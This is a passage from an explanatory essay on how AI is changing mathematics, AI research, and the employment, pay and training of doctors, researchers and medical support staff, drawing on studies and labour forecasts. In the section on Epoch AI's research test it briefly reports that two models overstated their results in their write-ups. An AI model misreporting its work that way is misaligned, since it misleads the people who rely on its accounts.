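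It is also unclear how much explaining people could keep up with. If an expert needs two weeks to understand each paper, OpenAI's October release would take one person about 14 years. The world's mathematicians could easily divide that work among themselves. But if AI companies released as much every week, reading it all would take more than 700 mathematicians working full time, and mathematicians would have to choose which results to study.

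Mathematicians also hope to keep the task of choosing questions. Even writing a question down can take a lot of judgement (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a website. AI systems have since solved some of these problems, but nobody could have credited them with a solution without first deciding what the problem was.

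The Association for Human Mathematics seems to want mathematicians to control which questions are worked on. It condemned OpenAI's release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that nobody asked Ramanujan for his identities either. Choosing questions may not stay a human task for long. Leech and colleagues judged the importance of OpenAI's results by counting how many appeared in a "top 500" ranked by AI models.

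Others defend understanding for its own sake, whether or not AI needs it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a dispute at the California Institute of Technology, where students planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and about 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. The two sides agreed to have the teams look for better proofs of old results instead. One candidate was a proof published in 1963 that runs to more than 250 pages and fills an entire journal issue. Teams would have 40 hours, and some would then spend two months writing up their work with mentors.

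Djbinder compares mathematicians with Go players, who kept competing with each other after a computer beat them, because people still want to see which player is better. Mathematicians have less protection, since once someone has proved a theorem, proving it again isn't a discovery. But understanding is harder to pass on than a proof. Each generation has to learn why a theorem is true, and a better explanation is worth having even for a result that is sixty years old.

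This may support teachers and writers better than it supports researchers. It may also turn mathematics into something people do mainly for pleasure. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Garry Tan welcomed the return of the "gentleman scientist", the wealthy amateur who pays for his own research. But Tan was responding to another of Alpöge's results with Claude, and Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on that kind of problem. On problems that need long guidance, professionals have so far got the most out of AI. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which is evidence that many problems don't need long guidance.

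### How much AI research agents can carry out

AI research is the other field in which computers can do much of the checking. A typical project is to change how a model learns, train it and see whether its score improves. The work needs no animals or chemicals, so an AI agent can run the whole experiment.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) covers tasks that researchers had handed to OpenAI's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

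How much time researchers save depends on how long it takes to tell which attempts worked. The table covers a hypothetical 100 tasks of three hours each, where checking each attempt takes half an hour and failed attempts have no benefit.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by agents | 23 | 46 |
| Hours of work saved | 69 | 138 |
| Hours spent checking | 50 | 50 |
| Net hours saved | 19 | 88 |

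The success rate doubled, but the time saved rose more than fourfold. If a computer could have done all the checking, the saving would have been 69 hours even in March. Automated checking therefore matters most while an AI is still unreliable, because people lose little time when the AI fails.

OpenAI's percentages come from work that its researchers chose to delegate. The figures understate the agents' progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent. The company also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, so OpenAI is spending heavily to make its researchers more productive rather than using agents as a cheap substitute for them.

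### Whether AI has research judgement

A researcher also has to decide which ideas to pursue, which experiment to run next and what a result means. Studies that test these abilities in AI have reached very different conclusions.

The most favourable is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which covers eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a coding agent that was the same for everyone ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best attempt on each task from 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best experts were ahead until around the middle of 2026.

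*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on that many pairs, so the model was barely better than chance. Wang reran the test in November with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Khanna and his colleagues credit with the main ideas for their algorithm, scored below it.

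Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Those two didn't need to come up with the idea, so some of the difficulty must lie in making the method work.

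In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are very few, and the original authors may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own, but they also knew best what a good answer would look like.

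The studies reach different conclusions partly because "judgement" means something different in each. In TasteVal the goal is fixed and each experiment returns a result, so a model that chooses badly at first can use the results to correct itself. In TASTE there are no experiments, so the model has to predict from a description whether a project is worth doing. The difference is similar to that between proving a stated theorem and deciding which theorem is worth proving.

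The models in Epoch AI's test also got a score from every experiment and mostly failed, so feedback isn't the whole explanation. They had to find an approach that nobody had described to them, whereas an efficient researcher can do well on many tasks by choosing sensibly among familiar options. The models were also older than Opus 5.5, and newer ones are hard to test on the same problem once they have learned about the answer in training. Any test of this kind stops working soon after the human invention becomes public, so Epoch AI would need a steady supply of unpublished inventions.

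TasteVal also measures how much computing a model uses, which a computer can count, whereas TASTE measures agreement with experts. By the study's own estimate, experts would match the labels only about three-quarters of the time. A model that disagreed with them might have poor judgement, or might be right about proposals they misjudged. To find out, somebody would have to carry out both projects in each pair, up to 184 projects in all, which would take far longer than checking a proof.

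## Jobs, pay and training places for doctors and researchers

Jobs for doctors and researchers depend on whom hospitals, universities and companies choose to hire, which tests of AI's diagnosis and research judgement don't measure. American hospitals still want more doctors than they can find. *The current state of the physician workforce* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026) reports that about 59% of healthcare executives consider specialist doctors the hardest clinical staff to hire.

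The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 862,800 jobs for doctors in 2025 and expects 4% more by 2035, about the same growth as for all occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Median pay, May 2025 | Forecast change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 862,800 | $275,930 | +4% |
| Psychiatrists | 30,000 | $281,870 | +7% |
| Pathologists | 11,800 | $312,400 | +5% |
| Family doctors | 114,300 | $244,180 | +3% |
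| General paediatricians | 42,200 | $210,040 | +1% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | $50,980 | +3.5% |

The Bureau explains these differences by patients' needs. More old people and more chronic illness mean more work for most doctors, while a falling number of children means less for paediatricians. AI seems to play little part in its forecasts. Pathologists spend much of their time looking for disease in images of tissue, which resembles the work Hinton expected AI to take from radiologists, yet the Bureau expects them to do slightly better than doctors in general. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the agency usually adjusts for a new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. Its forecasts therefore assume that AI won't change medicine much, so they can't be used as evidence that it won't.

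The Bureau also expects about 22,100 openings for doctors each year, or 221,000 over ten years. Growth accounts for only 31,300 of these. The rest, about 190,000, would replace doctors who retire or change occupation. So hospitals could shrink the profession by a fifth within a decade without dismissing anyone, by not replacing doctors who leave.

### What the shortage forecasts assume

The most quoted forecast of a doctor shortage comes from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. Its *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects a shortage of 141,160 full-time doctors in 2038, about 14% of the 990,869 active in 2023. If the number of doctors stayed the same, each would have to treat about 14% more patients to close the gap. The AI scribes described earlier save less than 5% of a working day, so they would close about a third of the gap, and only if doctors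 spent all the saved time on patients.

HRSA's model assumes that people in the future will use the same care as people of their age and background use today. HRSA's *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* includes scenarios such as doctors retiring two years earlier or 10% more graduates entering the workforce, but none about AI. HRSA's *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025) acknowledges that AI could transform how patients receive care and that the model may not capture such changes. The model also leaves out wages, which would normally rise in a shortage and attract more workers.

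Even without AI, forecasts of the doctor shortage vary widely. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) cites an earlier HRSA forecast of a shortage of 187,130 doctors in 2037, and an Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) forecast of between 13,500 and 86,000 in 2036. The AAMC concedes in *Why health workforce projections are worth doing* that long-term forecasts of the past two decades "have not been precisely accurate". The range is too wide to show whether AI will bring a surplus of doctors.

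The current shortage is better established. *Primary care provider gaps ranked by state* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the number of Americans living in areas with too few primary care clinicians rose from 76.3 million in 2024 to 92.3 million in 2025. *The physician shortage by specialty* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that by 2038 there will be enough doctors to meet 95% of demand in metropolitan areas but only 42% elsewhere.

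Unmet need creates jobs only if somebody pays for the care. When nobody does, a shortage can last for years, as it has in Canada. Since 2003, Canada has ranked near the bottom in doctors per person among 22 high-income countries with universal health care, according to Moir and Esmail (2026) in *Canada’s doctor shortage crisis is far from over*, a commentary from a free-market think tank. Millions of Canadians have no regular family doctor. If AI made each visit cheaper, a government could treat more of these patients for the same money, or treat the same number for less.

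### Training places and students' choices

In the United States, public funding also limits how many doctors can train. After medical school, a doctor needs three to nine years of residency to qualify in a specialty. AMGA's *2026 Provider Shortage* (2026), a brief from an association of medical groups, reports that Medicare spends over $16 billion a year on residencies, about 75% of their cost. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why new estimates project a smaller physician shortage*, a federal cap dating from 1996 has kept the number of residency places from growing as fast as medical schools.

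The cap and the licensing rules keep doctors scarce and probably help keep their pay high. They also slow any response to AI. A student who starts medical school in 2026 will finish residency between 2033 and 2039, so she has to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

HRSA reports that medical schools had 99,562 students in 2024–25, up 5.8% in four years. This is only weak evidence that AI isn't discouraging people from becoming doctors, because schools have far more applicants than places and could fill their classes even if many people lost interest.

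Students' choice of specialty could react faster, as it did in emergency medicine. A study for the specialty's professional associations forecast in 2021 that the United States would have nearly 8,000 too many emergency doctors by 2030. Unfilled residency places in emergency medicine rose from 14 in the 2021 match to over 550 in 2023, then fell to 135 in 2024. The forecast wasn't the only cause, because the pandemic had also made emergency departments miserable places to work. But if forecasts can put students off a specialty this quickly, predictions about AI could create shortages in the specialties that sound easiest to automate, even if the predictions are wrong. The fall in radiology applicants since 2023 may be an early example.

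### Researchers, budgets and interest rates

The Bureau expects employment in life, physical and social science occupations to grow by 7.5% between 2025 and 2035, twice as fast as employment overall. It expects 21.8% growth for computer and information research scientists, partly because of demand for research on AI. But the 7.5% figure is a poor guide to university science, because it includes laboratory technicians and leaves out most professors, whom the Bureau counts as teachers.

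The number of scientists depends heavily on research budgets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003. Universities hired more researchers, who then applied for more grants. When the budget stopped growing, the share of applications it funded fell from about a third to about a fifth. Scientists still had plenty to study, but NIH didn't have enough money to pay them all, and AI doesn't remove that limit.

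Under the formula in the first section, cheaper research eliminates no jobs when the budget is fixed, provided the AI is free. OpenAI's median researcher uses AI worth $600,000 a year at list prices, enough to pay nearly ten new postdoctoral researchers the 2025 minimum NIH stipend. Few university laboratories spend nearly that much, but any grant money they spend on computing is unavailable for salaries. If funders don't raise their budgets, AI companies could capture part of the savings, and laboratories could employ fewer people while publishing more.

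Recent losses of research posts have clearer causes than AI. In March 2025, the University of Massachusetts' medical school withdrew offers to new biomedical doctoral students because of uncertainty about federal funding. That October, the Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard would cut its doctoral places in science by more than 75% for two years, citing research funding and a higher tax on its endowment. Cuts like these affect everyone who depends on that funding, including students who would have done laboratory work. AI would probably reduce hiring first for work such as programming and data analysis, even at institutions with secure funding.

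Interest rates matter most in biotechnology, because young companies depend on investors' money for years before they sell anything, and investors can earn more elsewhere when rates rise. Fierce Biotech's tracker counted 119 rounds of layoffs in 2022, 187 in 2023 and 192 in 2024. Most of the increase came right after rates went up, when language models were doing little of these companies' research. Some companies may since have decided that AI lets them manage with fewer scientists, but layoff counts don't distinguish those cuts from cuts caused by a shortage of cash.

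Drug companies are also changing whom they want to hire. BioSpace's *Data Scientist Fourth Fastest-Growing U.S. Job, Says BLS* notes that data scientists have become more important to these companies, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest forecast is that employment of data scientists will grow 34.6% by 2035. A chemist who loses her job because of this change has not, strictly speaking, been replaced by AI.

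### Support jobs

Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' recordings into written records, so software that writes notes could replace them entirely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical transcriptionists* (2001) reports close to 100,000 employees in 1999, excluding the self-employed, and its later *Medical Transcriptionists* reports 42,000 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $40,410. Much of that decline came before language models, as hospitals adopted speech recognition and electronic records and sent typing abroad.

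The Bureau forecasts that the occupation will lose only 1,900 jobs over the next decade. It has lost more than that in an average year since 1999, and AI scribes have made the work easier to automate than ever. The previous forecast, a loss of 2,200 jobs (4.9%) between 2024 and 2034, already looks too low. It implies that there were about 45,000 jobs in 2024. The estimate for a year later is 42,000, so the occupation may already have lost more jobs than were forecast for the whole decade, although the annual estimates are too rough to be sure.

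Human scribes, who sit in on consultations and type the notes, are just as exposed. Many are students hoping to get into medical school, so if they lost the job, they would also lose one of the few ways to watch doctors work before committing to become one.

High exposure to AI needn't mean fewer jobs for medical coders, who translate records into the codes used to bill insurers. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) ranks medical records specialists, the group that includes coders, fourth of 756 occupations for exposure, based largely on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Yet the Bureau forecast that their number would grow by 7.1% from 2024 to 2034. An ageing population produces more records to code, but a coder who checks an AI's suggestions can handle more of them. As with transcriptionists, the forecast may not yet reflect AI's effects, so it is uncertain whether the extra records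 will keep as many coders employed.

Laboratory technicians are better protected from AI than research assistants who work at a computer, because AI needs expensive robots to handle samples. In universities, these assistants often apply for doctoral places a year or two later. If supervisors stop hiring them, the number of established scientists won't change at first.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

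The best evidence that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring comes from a study of payroll records first published in August 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extend it to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They use records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divide occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compare employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

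Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers in the exposed jobs show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell most in jobs where Claude users mostly hand over tasks instead of working on them with the AI.

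#### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and other economists have proposed several alternatives:

- **Interest rates.** Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point out that rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. But allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the result almost unchanged, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked.
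- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler find that much of the link with AI disappears once they account for working from home, perhaps because new recruits are harder to train remotely. In the payroll data it doesn't disappear. The two studies use different sources, so this dispute is still open.
- **An earlier decline.** Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, these jobs boomed in 2020 and then lost about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Some 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
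- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Allowing for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18% to 9%. The pandemic may have harmed students' education, or AI may be best at exactly what universities teach.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only two in a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. ADP has few very small firms as customers, and its sample overrepresents people in exposed occupations. AI seems likely to have reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, but 19% is probably too high an estimate of its effect nationwide.

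#### Whether it reaches medicine and science

The study offers little evidence about doctors or senior scientists. American doctors usually finish medical school at about 26, and most scientists with doctorates are older than that. The main results also combine all occupations, so they don't show what happened in hospitals or laboratories. The 2025 version mentioned nursing aides as an example of a job with little exposure to AI, where employment had held up.

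The results are more relevant to the research assistants and junior analysts who work alongside the experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from practice. If so, a new graduate who knows the methods but has never run a study is the easiest person in a laboratory to replace. Medical graduates also know more from books than from practice, but hospitals have a reason to keep them because Medicare pays much of the cost of their training.

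### Nurses who could do doctors' work

In his 2024 essay "AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class", David Autor argued that AI's main opportunity is to help people with some training make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. Nurses could diagnose and treat more patients on their own if AI supplied knowledge they lacked and warned them of mistakes. Patients would find care more easily, and nurses could earn more. Doctors would face more competition, so their pay might fall.

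Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a graduate degree who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. HRSA reports that their number grew by 38.5% between 2020 and 2024, and the Bureau expects another 41% by 2035, the fastest growth of any occupation. Primary care already has more nurse practitioners than doctors, about 375,000 compared with 340,000, according to HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce 2025* (2025). Changes in state law and the shortage of doctors made this growth possible. AI had little to do with it, since most of the growth came before AI was much use in a clinic.

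Those changes in the law also moved money from doctors to nurse practitioners and to whoever pays for care. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs with states that didn't. Where only doctors could prescribe them, doctors earned more, nurse practitioners earned less, and a routine check-up for a child cost 3% to 16% more. The researchers found no sign that the restrictions made children safer. Where an insurer sets a fixed fee, though, the clinic or its AI supplier could keep any savings.

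Part of a doctor's extra pay reflects better care. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied patients in 44 emergency departments for American veterans, where chance largely decided who saw a doctor and who saw a nurse practitioner. The nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse on average, especially in severe cases. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. AI could help nurse practitioners most with severe cases if they follow its good advice, which the Nairobi clinicians often didn't do.

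A more serious problem for Autor's argument is that AI may leave the nurse too little to decide. He expects her to need real training, because people without it can't use the AI's advice safely. If the AI becomes reliable enough to decide alone, a clinic could hire someone with less training to carry out its decisions. Patients would still benefit, but Autor and Thompson's work on inventory clerks suggests that the nurse's pay would fall along with the doctor's.

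In the near term, specialists' jobs are at less risk than family doctors' jobs. Early results from a workforce model that the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) built with the research institute RAND suggest that moving tasks to other clinicians could greatly reduce the shortage of primary care doctors, but would reduce shortages in other specialties less. Family doctors therefore face competition from nurses as well as AI.

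#### Countries with few doctors

Autor's argument is strongest in poor countries, where patients often have no doctor to see instead of a nurse using AI. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

But these countries may be short of money to pay health workers, as well as short of workers. Kenyan doctors went on strike for nearly two months in 2024, partly because the government had trained medical graduates and then delayed giving them paid internships, saying it couldn't afford them. AI Consult is so cheap that a government with a tight budget might buy it for its clinical officers and put off hiring doctors even longer. Patients could still be much better off than they are now, though not as well off as they would be with both AI Consult and more doctors.

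### Forecasts and what they can be tested against

In 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, one of the most pessimistic forecasts. Jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen by about a tenth since late 2022, so the decline would have to speed up greatly to reach half by 2030. The losses would include many junior research jobs, though his forecast is not about doctors.

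In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes a goal of building machines that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by themselves by 2050, and considers progress "ahead of schedule". King, who built an early robot scientist, thinks people are still better at handling the physical world and recognizing which questions are important. The forecast is about what machines will be able to do, so universities could still employ as many scientists as they do now if it comes true.

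Other forecasters expect little change for doctors. In Metaculus' *Physicians*, which collects forecasts of employment up to 2035, Ľuboš Saloky expects modest growth and thinks AI "will not significantly change these numbers in either direction". Nathan Metzger calls the demand for healthcare "nigh on infinite" and also expects legal accountability to protect doctors' jobs. Demand may be close to infinite if care is free, but judging by Canada and Kenya, budgets seem to run out before that demand is met.

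Ariel and Balicer (2026), in *92 million jobs will disappear. Will AI replace doctors?*, warn against forecasting jobs from a machine's abilities alone. Doctors who treated tuberculosis in the sanatoriums of Davos lost their work without any machine replacing them, because antibiotics cured their patients. Elevator operators kept their jobs for decades after self-service elevators appeared around 1900, because people refused to ride without an operator. Similarly, AI could eliminate doctors' jobs by helping to cure a disease that thousands of them now treat, or it could go unused long after it works.

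The case of elevator operators is a reason not to read too much into today's employment figures. Those figures, including the ones for radiologists, reflect the limited tools that hospitals have used so far, not an AI that could look after a patient by itself. Measures of exposure to AI have a similar problem. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the theoretical scores it combines are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. They also treat the tasks in a job as independent, which ignores bottlenecks.

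If AI starts to replace doctors, job offers to newly qualified specialists should fall first, as they seem to have done for young people in other jobs exposed to AI. The total number of doctors will be one of the last figures to change, because most practising doctors would stay until they retired. A fall in offers would point most strongly to AI if it happened in a specialty where patients were still waiting for appointments, because weak demand or a surplus of doctors could not easily explain it.
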